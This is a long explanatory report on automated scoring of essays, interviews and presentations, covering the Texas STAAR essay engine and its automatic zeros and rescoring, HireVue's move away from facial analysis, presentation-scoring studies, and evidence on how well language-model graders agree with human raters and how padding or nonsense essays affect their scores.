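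Even when an answer has no code, the engine may send it to a person. It sends about one in ten of these answers at random, to check its scoring, and also sends those whose scores are least likely to be right. To find those answers, Cambium fits a second, smaller model that uses the pattern of the scoring models' probabilities to estimate the chance that the engine's score matches the raters'. The tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to a person, who does not see the engine's score. Cambium applied this cut-off with both the original and the retrained models, so about 16% of answers went to people because of a low estimate.

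Flagging low-confidence essays seems to work. On the English II essay, the engine's conventions score matched the raters' total for 59% of the random sample but only 27% of the low-confidence essays. The raters also agreed with one another less on the low-confidence essays, so many of these are hard for anyone to score. But the cut-off is a quota that flags the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, however reliable or unreliable their scores are, and an answer just above it keeps its engine score.

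### How closely the engine matched the raters

The agency set limits in advance. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with raters could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the raters' agreement with each other. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most, could be at most 0.10 below theirs. For essays, kappa had to reach 0.70. For both short answers and essays, the standardized mean difference, which shows whether the engine or the raters score more generously, could not exceed 0.15 in either direction. Scores for ideas have a standard deviation of about 2, so the engine could score essays 0.3 of a point lower than the raters on average and still pass.

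All 24 questions passed on the random sample. The engine matched the raters on 87.1% of short answers, while two raters matched each other on 84.8%. On essays, its total matched the raters' total exactly in 49% to 61% of cases, depending on the grade and the part of the rubric, and differed by more than a point in 7% to 13%. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

About a sixth of the essays in the sample had also been used in the retraining or its tests, which makes the engine look slightly better than it is, though the essays that Cambium kept out of training gave nearly the same results. The sample also includes low-confidence answers, on which the engine's score never counts, so the engine probably does better on the answers it scores alone than these figures suggest.

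The agency then applied the same limits within seven groups of pupils. These are the averages for the eight essays, where a positive mean difference means that the raters were more generous than the engine:

| Group | Conventions: kappa | Conventions: mean difference | Ideas: kappa | Ideas: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Boys | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
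| Black | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Latino | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| White | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.87 | −0.02 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| English learners | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.87 | −0.04 |

The differences between groups were tiny, and if anything the engine scored English learners slightly higher than the raters did. Results varied more on single questions. On the English I essay, the engine's conventions scores were 0.13 of a standard deviation below the raters' for white pupils and 0.04 below for English learners. The only failures were on one English II short answer, where the engine's agreement was 5.8 points below the raters' for English learners and 5.5 points below for boys. It was 4.6 points below for all pupils, so the engine was weak on this question overall, and these two groups fell just past the limit.

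This is good evidence that the engine did not add a noticeable bias of its own. Since the comparison is with raters' scores, it can't reveal a prejudice the raters share. The agency did not report results for Asian pupils or pupils with disabilities.

### Whom the automatic zeros hit

The agreement tests have a larger gap, because Cambium removed every answer with a condition code before running them, to test how well the engine applies the rubric. The 320,000 automatic zeros are therefore missing from all the figures above, including those for each group. They were probably never in the random sample, which holds 9.0% of all essays but almost exactly 10% of those left after the automatic zeros are removed, as it would if the engine drew the sample only from the remaining essays.

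So the tests cannot show which pupils got the automatic zeros. English learners probably get more than their share, since a pupil with little English may write in Spanish, write only eight words, or copy from the passage.

By the agency's own counts, automatic codes removed 1.4% of the two-point short answers and 12.4% of the essays in English I. English learners wrote 26.8% of the sampled short answers but only 24.0% of the sampled essays. If much the same pupils answered both questions, a rough estimate from these totals is that the codes removed one in five of the English learners' essays and one in ten of everyone else's. Third grade shows no such pattern, even though automatic zeros were most common there. English learners in that grade wrote 20.0% of the sampled short answers and 20.1% of the sampled essays.

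A higher rate of automatic zeros would not by itself mean the zeros were wrong. Human raters also have codes for answers that are too short, copied or in another language, and they would probably have given most of these essays a zero. But the agency could check the code for unfamiliar words because experts read those answers. Nobody reads the answers given the six other codes, so the agency has no such check for them.

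Schools may also have had the wrong idea of how these answers are scored. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to school districts, said that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers. These included answers of just a few words, copied answers and answers in another language. According to the spring 2024 report, those three kinds of answers did not go to human scorers. The letter was about the December 2023 test, so the procedure may have changed by spring, although the agency used data from spring 2023 to choose the codes and decide where to send the answers.

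### The dispute over zeros

The letter was a response to complaints after Texas first used the engine in December 2023. Roughly 8 in 10 written answers on that season's English II exam got a zero, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people did all the scoring, according to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, published by the teachers' union Texas AFT. The state replied that many pupils who take the exam in the fall are retaking it after a low score. The Texas Education Agency also said in slides that the test redesign had changed the essays and their rubrics, which affected scores too.

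Both available comparisons are flawed. Comparing December with the previous spring mixes retakers with everyone else. Comparing it with the previous December would match retakers with retakers, but the redesign happened between the two.

The spring 2024 results favor the state. About 30% of English II essays got a zero that season, counting the automatic zeros. The engine was in use then too, so it does not produce 80% zeros when a normal mix of pupils takes the test. On all eight essays in the random sample, the engine gave a zero for ideas less often than the raters did. The difference was widest in fifth grade, at 38% for the engine and 47% for the raters. There could still have been a fault specific to December. Having people rescore that December's zeros would have been the best test, but the state offered districts only counts of the zeros and an appointment to view the essays, with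 no rescoring requests allowed there, because it might reuse the questions.

### Why rescoring requests tripled

Districts can pay to have a person rescore an answer. They requested this 2,758 times for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 times in 2025 and 64,489 times in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally given 58% of these answers their scores, and people had scored the other 42%.

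Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase to superintendents and the press telling districts that they could request rescoring. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, attributed it to a lack of trust in the scores, whether people or machines assign them. Both could be right. There were few corrections relative to the 3.2 million pupils who took the tests, and San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed for under 0.5% of all written reading answers.

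In a separate correction that summer, the state gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit after experts reviewed brief typed answers and accepted, for example, "ferst" for "first". The engine had scored none of these answers, as The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) explains.

The engine gave 58% of the scores that the state later raised, but it gives most of the scores overall. If its share in 2026 was about the same as in 2024, it gave 72% of all scores, and the scores people gave were raised nearly twice as often as the engine's.

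That does not show that people are worse scorers, either, because the engine sends them the answers that are hardest to score. Districts also choose carefully which answers to submit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a request costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the state rescores an essay for free when the pupil is one point short of the next performance level. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests and got higher scores on 34%. Statewide, if all 13,300 corrections came from requests, about 21% of the 64,489 requests led to a correction.

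Comparing the engine with human scorers requires knowing what share of the scores submitted by the districts each gave. If the engine gave 72% of them, reviewers raised about 17% of its scores and 31% of the human scores. If it gave only 45%, the figures would be 27% and 16%. Reviewers raised a larger share of the engine's scores than of the human scores only if the engine gave less than 58% of those submitted.

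Even that comparison would cover only scores that a district thought too low, since no district pays to have a generous score reviewed. The random sample avoids this problem because nobody chose its answers for their scores. In 2024 the engine agreed with raters on that sample about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but only on answers that had not automatically received a zero.

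## How a machine scores an interview or a presentation

Once a program has turned a spoken answer into text, it can score the text much as it would an essay. A recording also captures the speaker's voice and often their face and hands, so developers must decide whether to score those too. HireVue, a well-known seller of interview scoring, once scored applicants' words, voices and faces but now scores only their words. Presentation systems still commonly measure voice, face and gesture because presentation rubrics award points for delivery.

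### One answer, from recording to score

Suppose an applicant for a customer service job gets 90 seconds to describe how she once dealt with an angry customer, and she speaks 210 words.

A speech recognition program first converts the speech to text. It estimates which speech sounds occur in each fraction of a second and picks the words that best fit both those sounds and the surrounding words. Engineers judge the result by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a candidate speaks 210 words and the program gets 12 wrong, misses six and adds three, the rate is 21 ÷ 210, or 10%. In a guide for employers, HireVue says the average error rate of its English transcription is below 10%, compared with 5% to 10% for human transcribers.

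The word error rate counts all words equally. If the program transcribes "I refunded the customer" as "I refused the customer", the rate rises by less than half a percentage point, but the mistake turns a good answer into a bad one. Speech recognition also makes more errors with some accents than with others, so some groups' transcripts are less accurate. According to HireVue's help pages, a quiet or noisy recording, too few words or a very strong accent can make a transcript unusable, and one unusable answer leaves the whole interview without a score.

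Next, a program may measure the voice. It tracks loudness and pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal cords vibrate, and records the average and variation of each. The applicant speaks 210 words in a minute and a half, a pace of 140 words a minute. If her pauses add up to 18 seconds, they fill 20% of the answer, and she speaks at 175 words a minute between them. Other measures describe the mixture of frequencies that makes one voice sound different from another. Voice measures also reflect traits unrelated to the answer. Women's voices are usually higher than men's, so pitch can act as a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that reveals a person's group without naming it.

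Measuring the video produces far more numbers. *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (Suen and Hung, 2026) describes a presentation system that uses software to mark 478 points on the face, in three dimensions, in every frame. At 30 frames a second, a 90-second answer would yield almost 3.9 million coordinates. To condense them, the system splits the video into two-second clips and calculates the points' average positions, the distances between them and their speed in each clip. This leaves 3,780 numbers for the face and seven for eye movements. An applicant who reads the question on her screen instead of looking into the camera may appear to be looking away.

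Finally, a model turns the measurements into a score. For each clip, Suen and Hung combine the numbers for the face and eyes with 203 for the voice and 384 for the meaning of the words, 4,374 in all. They feed these to XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pitch varies by more than a certain amount, and raises or lowers the score slightly depending on the results. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. For a system that uses only the words, developers can instead train a neural network on rated transcripts, as they do with essays.

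Suppose the model gives the applicant 3.4 out of 5 for customer service, while a panel of raters would have given her 3.7 on average. An error of this size is ordinary. In an Amazon study of spoken answers, described below, the model's scores typically differed from the raters' average by about a third of a point. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, said in 2021 that employers generally saw applicants grouped into tiers, and HireVue lets employers set the thresholds. The error does no harm unless it moves her across a threshold. If this employer sets one at 3.5, the error puts her in the wrong tier.

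### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

Early research on interview scoring used people's words, tone of voice and facial expressions together. The MIT project that collected hirability ratings of 69 students used them to predict those ratings. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, used them to estimate personality traits from 1,073 mock interviews.

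HireVue sold employers a system that scored job interviews. A 2019 Washington Post article, quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, described how the system ranked applicants by an "employability" score based on their facial movements, word choice and speaking voice. Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score, according to *In re HireVue* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. In November 2019, EPIC complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC alleged that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and that the company had deceptively denied using facial recognition (EPIC, 2021). HireVue said it had done nothing illegal.

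HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. In a company statement, *Industry leadership*, chief data scientist Zuloaga (2021) wrote that language software had improved so much that adding nonverbal data to the words no longer made the predictions noticeably better. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker told Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that the feature added some value for customers, "but it wasn't worth the concern."

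Facial expressions could make up as much as 30% of a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. Suppose that applicants who speak warmly about helping a customer also tend to smile. A model that measures both splits the weight between the words and the smile. If developers remove the smile, the words take over its weight, and most applicants' scores hardly change. The scores that change are those of people whose faces don't match their words in the usual way, such as someone with partial facial paralysis. The average change can therefore be small even if these applicants' scores change a lot.

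Merve Hickok, an AI ethics consultant, told SHRM that facial expressions differ with culture, context and disability, and that applicants can fake them. She also said that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of job success. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, told Wired that you can learn little about a person from a smile. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected to using AI to infer anyone's ability from video, audio or text, an objection that also applies to systems that don't analyze faces.

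HireVue moved in stages toward scoring only what candidates said. In early 2021, pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in its scores, and the company was checking them for bias. By March 2022, its tools assessed no visual or audio aspects of an interview, according to a company summary (HireVue, 2022). Later research supports the change, at least for scoring cognitive ability. In *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) found that what people said in mock interviews was the best guide to their cognitive ability, and that neither their voices nor their facial behavior improved the estimate.

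### Scoring what the applicant says

HireVue now scores interviews by competency, a skill or habit that a job requires, such as adaptability or problem solving. Its psychologists and the employer decide together which competencies matter for the job. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), each competency has its own questions and its own model. HireVue made the 19 models by further training RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, on a total of more than 1.5 million interview transcripts.

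When an applicant answers a question, the version of the model for that competency turns the transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second model converts the list into a score. The company fitted this second model to the ratings of trained people, who used scales that describe typical behavior at each level from novice to expert, and penalized it during training for score gaps between groups. The company says that matching meaning instead of particular words makes it harder for applicants to gain points by using certain phrases. It reports that the scores correlate with those of expert raters at 0.69 on average, across 99,411 answers.

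For *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study at Amazon, Liu, McNeney and colleagues collected recorded answers to five workplace scenarios from 3,174 recently hired staff and interns. The average answer lasted 43 seconds. Forty psychologists, trained for four weeks on sample recordings with agreed scores, rated each person on seven skills, including active listening and decision-making. The researchers kept the 1,709 people whom at least five psychologists had rated and averaged each person's ratings for each skill. They trained a neural network on the transcripts of 70% of these people, used another 15% to choose between versions and tested the model on the remaining 256 people. In that test, the model's scores for each skill correlated with the average ratings at 0.66 to 0.74.

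This is close to the best that any model could have done, because the ratings were noisy. The reliability of a single psychologist's rating was only 0.21 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues report 0.91 to 0.94 for the averaged ratings, but those figures appear to describe an average over all 40 psychologists, and only five or six rated each person. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). This formula gives the reported figures when k is 40, and roughly 0.57 to 0.71 when k is five or six. A model's correlation with a rating cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, so the limit here is between 0.75 and 0.84.

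Liu and colleagues gave the model only text because voices carry strong signs of gender and other group membership, and a model might learn to base its scores on them. But the psychologists listened to the recordings, after training on how to avoid bias. If some of them still marked down people with an accent, the model could learn to mark down turns of phrase that go with that accent, even though it could not detect the accent itself. The participants also had jobs already and nothing to lose, so their answers may differ from those of anxious applicants.

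Scoring each skill separately can also make the results look more precise than they are. People whom the psychologists rated highly on one skill tended to get high ratings on the others, and the model's scores for different skills were even more strongly correlated. Only the scores for oral communication were somewhat distinct from the rest.

The same problem appears when a large language model does the scoring. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people typed answers to 12 interview questions, and a large language model scored them on an 11-point scale for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The four scores were substantially correlated with one another, possibly because the model was largely scoring a single quality, such as how well a person writes. HireVue uses large language models for other tasks, including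 summarizing interviews for recruiters, but in 2026 it still scored recorded interviews with the 19 smaller models.

### When AI asks the questions

An AI interviewer collects answers, and the employer can have a person or another program score them. HireVue's interviewer uses OpenAI's models to write questions, hold the conversation and summarize it. A separate program can score the applicant's English, including fluency and pronunciation. Scoring these may be reasonable for a job that depends on speaking English to customers, but for other jobs it would bring back the influence of accent that scoring only the transcript was meant to avoid.

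Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer at the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions, in real hiring for customer service jobs. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomized 67,056 of them, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned to either a human recruiter or a voice AI. The other randomized applicants could choose between the two. Human recruiters assessed both kinds of interview, together with a standardized test, and decided whom to hire.

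Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 would get one after an AI interview. Among applicants who had a choice, 80% picked the AI. Most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do no better than people.

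In Jabarian and Henkel's explanation, the AI drew out more useful information because it covered the topics more consistently than a large staff of recruiters while still responding to each applicant. The later results fit this better than the possibility that recruiters were more generous towards AI interviews, since the extra people hired stayed in their jobs and were no less productive. The trial is strong evidence for AI as an interviewer in high-volume hiring of this kind, but it did not test AI as a scorer, because people judged every interview.

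### What a presentation rubric asks for

Presentation rubrics cover both what the speaker says and how. Becerra, Cobos and Daza (2026), in *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data*, give the 15 items that a university in Madrid uses for students' individual talks. Each gets a score from 1 to 5:

- **Content:** the opening, the development, the closing and the references
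- **Slides:** readable text, relevant visuals and visual balance
- **Delivery:** voice, body language, eye contact, use of other resources, holding attention, working without prompts, handling questions and mastery of the topic

A program can measure some qualities of a presentation directly. It can count the words on a slide or estimate how often the speaker faces the audience. Other qualities, such as mastery of the topic, require a judge who understands the subject.

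Developers have few rated talks to train on. Becerra and colleagues recorded 50 presentations by 65 students, using webcams, smartwatches and eye-tracking glasses, and collected ratings from teachers, classmates and the speakers themselves. In the individual talks, 40 of the 46 speakers were men. They list an earlier collection with 17 speakers and note that researchers have usually tested feedback systems on very few presenters, often in laboratories. Liang and colleagues also consider the shortage of rated presentations a main obstacle, since most recordings made for pronunciation training contain single words or short sentences. Recording and rating a ten-minute talk takes much longer than scoring an essay. Classmates could supply some of the ratings, because research cited by Becerra and colleagues found that two to four classmates together were as reliable as one teacher.

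### How closely machines match human graders

Suen and Hung used one of the larger collections, online course videos by 120 instructors in Taiwan. Three experts rated each video on seven items, and the researchers gave each two-second clip the ratings of the whole video. They trained a separate model for each item and tested it on instructors not in the training data. The table shows how well the models' scores matched the experts', from worst to best. The rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the recordings in the same order as the experts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average error is in points on a five-point scale.

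| Item | What influenced the model most | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest of the topic | Words (82%) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Soundness of the content | Words (83%) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Eye contact | Eye movements (80%) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Clarity of ideas | Voice (62%) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Facial expression and head movement | Face (49%) | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Overall rating | Face (35%) | 0.77 | 0.44 |
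| Voice | Voice (74%) | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The models were best at scoring the voice and worst at scoring the topic and the content, as one would expect from their measurements. Under the rubric, the content score should reflect whether the content is accurate and well supported, but a list of numbers summarizing what the speaker's sentences mean cannot show whether those sentences are true. The other 17% of the influence on the content score came from eye movements. Perhaps instructors who read from a script prepared more carefully, or perhaps the pattern occurred by chance in this collection. Either way, speakers could lose points for content because of where they looked. Similarly, the clarity score should reflect whether the ideas are clear, but the model relied mainly on the sound of the voice.

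The order of the items is less certain than it looks in the table. The 10,360 clips came from only 120 instructors, and the test set held 15% of those instructors, or about 18. With so few people, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.1, which is more than the difference between the best item and the worst.

*Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI* (Harsh, Prince and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to score short talks. Twenty students in India each spoke for about two minutes, explaining a technical idea to a non-technical audience. Software transcribed the talks and labelled the delivery every ten seconds, with labels such as "upright" for posture and "high" for loudness. The researchers gave each model one item of a 12-item rubric at a time, together with the transcript and any labels relevant to that item, and asked for a score from 0 to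 4. The rubric covers areas including the introduction, structure, supporting evidence and word choice, but not slides, because the students used none.

Researchers compared four models with expert raters using a weighted kappa, an agreement measure similar to QWK. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 0.41 across the 12 items. On vocal expression it scored 0.45, while the other three scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.09. Gemini's scores are well below the 0.81 to 0.92 that the Texas engine achieved on essays, but that engine was trained on thousands of rated essays and these models were given no examples. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

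Harsh and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes be right where the raters are wrong. When one student kept their hands folded throughout the talk, the model gave a 1 for nonverbal support and the raters gave a 3, which the researchers count as a mistake by the raters. But that item also covers posture and eye contact, and the labels don't record where the student was looking. The raters could have given a 3 for good posture and steady eye contact, which the model had no way to take into account.

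The voice labels have a different weakness. The software labeled a moment "high" in pitch if it fell in the top quarter of that speaker's own range, and "low" if it fell in the bottom quarter. A naturally high voice therefore does not affect the score. But a speaker who drones gets about as many "high" and "low" labels as a lively one, so the labels largely hide the monotony that the model is supposed to penalize under the rubric.

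### Coaching is easier than grading

Comparing speakers with themselves is a problem only if the score ranks them against other people. A coach wants to know whether the student used more variety than last week, or which part of the talk was rushed. Several coaching systems compare the learner's recording with a model version, as PresentCoach does, and then set a short exercise on the weakest point. A mistaken comment in coaching does little harm, as with practice essays.

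A grade has to mean the same thing for every student, and it has to cover the content. Of the 15 coaching systems that Liang and colleagues reviewed, only three check content at all. Those three mainly check whether the speaker covered the expected material, which is easier than judging the quality of the argument.

Suen and Hung also tested their system as a coach. Adults on a presentation course uploaded a video a few minutes long, saw their scores and could discuss them with a tutor built on a large language model. After 30 days they recorded a second video on the same topic. The 204 learners the researchers included improved on all seven items, by 0.39 to 0.90 standard deviations, and those who practiced more ended with higher scores.

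The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from giving the same talk again. The researchers excluded people who had not used the tutor, which may have left the more motivated learners. The models that gave the feedback also scored both videos, so learners could have raised their scores by adapting to what the models measure. If experts rated the two videos without knowing which came first, their ratings would show whether the talks had become better for an audience.

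## Agreement with raters and whether the right thing is measured

A speaker who practices with a scoring program can raise the score without giving a better talk. In psychology, the quality a score is meant to measure is called its construct. The construct of a state writing test is writing ability, and that of an interview may be problem solving or fitness for the job. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people infer it from a performance. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of its construct.

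The same feature can be part of what one test is meant to measure and a source of error in another. Spelling counts on Texas's essays, but it is not supposed to count on the test that *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examines, in which students explain how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project.

Agreement measures only how closely two scorers match. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers would give a pupil the same result, but that result would reveal little about how well the pupil writes.

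### Can a machine that agrees with raters replace them?

Christodoulou and Wheadon run an essay-assessment company whose judges, human or AI, choose the better of two pieces of writing. On creative writing, two people make the same choice about 85% of the time, and the AI and a person do so 82–83% of the time. Figures like these support a common argument for replacing raters:

1. The machine matches raters about as closely as raters match one another.
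2. Raters match one another because they recognize the construct.
3. So the machine measures the construct too, and can take a rater's place.

Some systems do match human raters, as the Texas engine did in 2024, at least on answers that had not received an automatic zero. The claim about why raters agree with each other is less certain, because they can also agree through a shared prejudice or habit, such as being impressed by length.

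A program can agree with a rater as closely as a second rater does without measuring writing quality. Suppose that two raters' scores correlate at 0.64 and that everything they have in common is real writing quality. Each rater's scores then correlate with quality at √0.64 = 0.8. If essay length also correlates with quality at 0.8, the scores of a program that only counts words will correlate with a rater's at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the same as a second rater's would. The program and the rater would differ on a long, bad essay, which pupils have a reason to write once they know that the program rewards length.

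Christodoulou and Wheadon offer evidence beyond agreement. Their AI's scores rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on writing would predict. When the AI and a person disagree sharply, it is often because the person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. This evidence is useful, but older children also write longer essays, so counting words might show some of the same growth. People still make 10% of the company's judgments. An exam board in England could not drop them entirely, since Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that using AI alone to determine a student's mark breaks the exam regulator's rules.

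### Nonsense essays, a bookshelf and an answer in German

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates wrote a program to test whether scoring engines would reward essays that had the right countable features but no meaning. Their BABEL generator turned up to three keywords into pages of gibberish, such as "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they built it in four weeks and that its essays earned high scores from all four engines they could access.

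E-rater scored essays on a practice website for the GRE. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 of its scores on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen were 6s, eighteen were 5s and four were 4s. The four essays that got a 4 were the only ones with fewer than 550 words, and fourteen of the sixteen that got a 6 had 950 words or more.

Perelman compares the engine's features to a room lined with books. The owner is probably well read, but anyone can buy books to fill a room. Students can likewise memorize long, rare words and pad their paragraphs to imitate good writing.

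A person also read each essay on the real GRE, and no student could have run the BABEL generator in the exam room, but ETS still built a filter for its essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) patented a method, described in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, that learns to separate nonsense essays from honest ones. Perelman objects that the filter catches essays from his program but not those of a student who uses the same tricks by hand. He also points out that in ETS's own research the newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays middling to high scores, even though the filter flagged them.

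In 2021, the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested interview software that estimated personality from video and found that a bookshelf behind the speaker changed the score. An applicant could affect their score this way by accident, through their choice of where to record. In the same year, MIT Technology Review reported that a hiring tool had given a reporter 6 out of 9 for her English after she answered in German.

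A system that scores only the transcript, as HireVue's now does, receives no image of the room. It still needs a separate check for answers in the wrong language, like the Texas engine's code for Spanish.

Walsh and Ivan tried several of the old tricks on a newer scorer, built with GPT-5 models. They altered 545 short answers and scored them again on the same scale of 1 to 5:

| Change to the answer | Average score |
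|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A summary of the scenario, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of the characters | 2.98 |

In Walsh and Ivan's study, pasting the answer in twice lowered scores, whereas it had raised them by 0.93 on a six-point scale in an earlier study of a different kind of neural scorer. The scorer also penalized off-topic answers heavily. Adding one memorized sentence still raised scores a little, and a coaching school could teach several. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer. They did not test BABEL-style nonsense, so the results are encouraging about padding but less informative about fluent, meaningless writing.

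### How well language models agree with human graders

Thirty-eight of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), with values from 0.00 to 0.97. Many fall below 0.70, the level that testing programs usually want. In a single study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the studies were too different. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and sample essays, and lower on ordinary classroom writing than on the public essay collections that researchers reuse.

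Most of those studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. For each model, they used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts, then tested that prompt on the rest. The models saw no sample essays.

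The best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. By this measure, GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan. Giving the models the university's full rubric did not help any of them and made Gemini's marks clearly worse.

All three models bunched their marks towards the middle:

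| Mark from staff (out of 100) | Average machine mark, compared with staff |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 points higher |
| 50–59 | 2.9 points higher |
| 60–64 | 1.7 points lower |
| 65–69 | 3.9 points lower |
| 70 and above (a First) | 11.9 points lower |

Some of this bunching would appear even if the machine marked perfectly, because staff marks contain errors and the assignments with the highest marks include some that were marked too generously. In older studies of British psychology degrees, two markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. Even at 0.47, a perfect marker would put two assignments that staff marked ten points apart 4.7 points apart on average. The models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart, so staff errors can explain only part of the bunching.

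Checking one model's marks against another's may miss mistakes, because models can make the same ones. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models they tested erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap comes from wrong marks by staff, which make all three models appear to err in the same direction. But averaging the models was no more accurate than using the best one, and the models agreed with one another most at Manchester, where they agreed least with staff.

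Machine and staff marks also seem to depend partly on different things. After the researchers allowed for differences between universities, measurable properties of the text, such as vocabulary and length, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in staff marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable relation to staff marks. If the marks are meant to measure knowledge of psychology, a machine that rewards sentence structure has a validity problem that agreement figures would not reveal.

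On average these models marked lower than staff. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research that found the opposite. Both results can be right, because models differ widely in how harshly they score overall.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured those differences in a pre-registered audit, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so the models were nearly interchangeable by that measure. But the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. Correlation does not reflect this gap, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves it unchanged.

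On 1,400 English essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained raters differed by 1% or less.

Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on one harsh model's scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to shift the model's scores upward. That cut the wrongful fails to 10% of the essays, but another 16% now passed despite failing on their human scores.

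Updates can also change how severely a model scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, and a school that changed versions between two years could mistake the shift for a change in its pupils. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

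Several of Sunkavalli's predictions were wrong. He expected updates to change severity but not agreement, yet agreement also changed in four of the five cases. He also expected the best model to come as close to a trained rater's scores as a second trained rater did, but this happened on only one of four sets of English essays.

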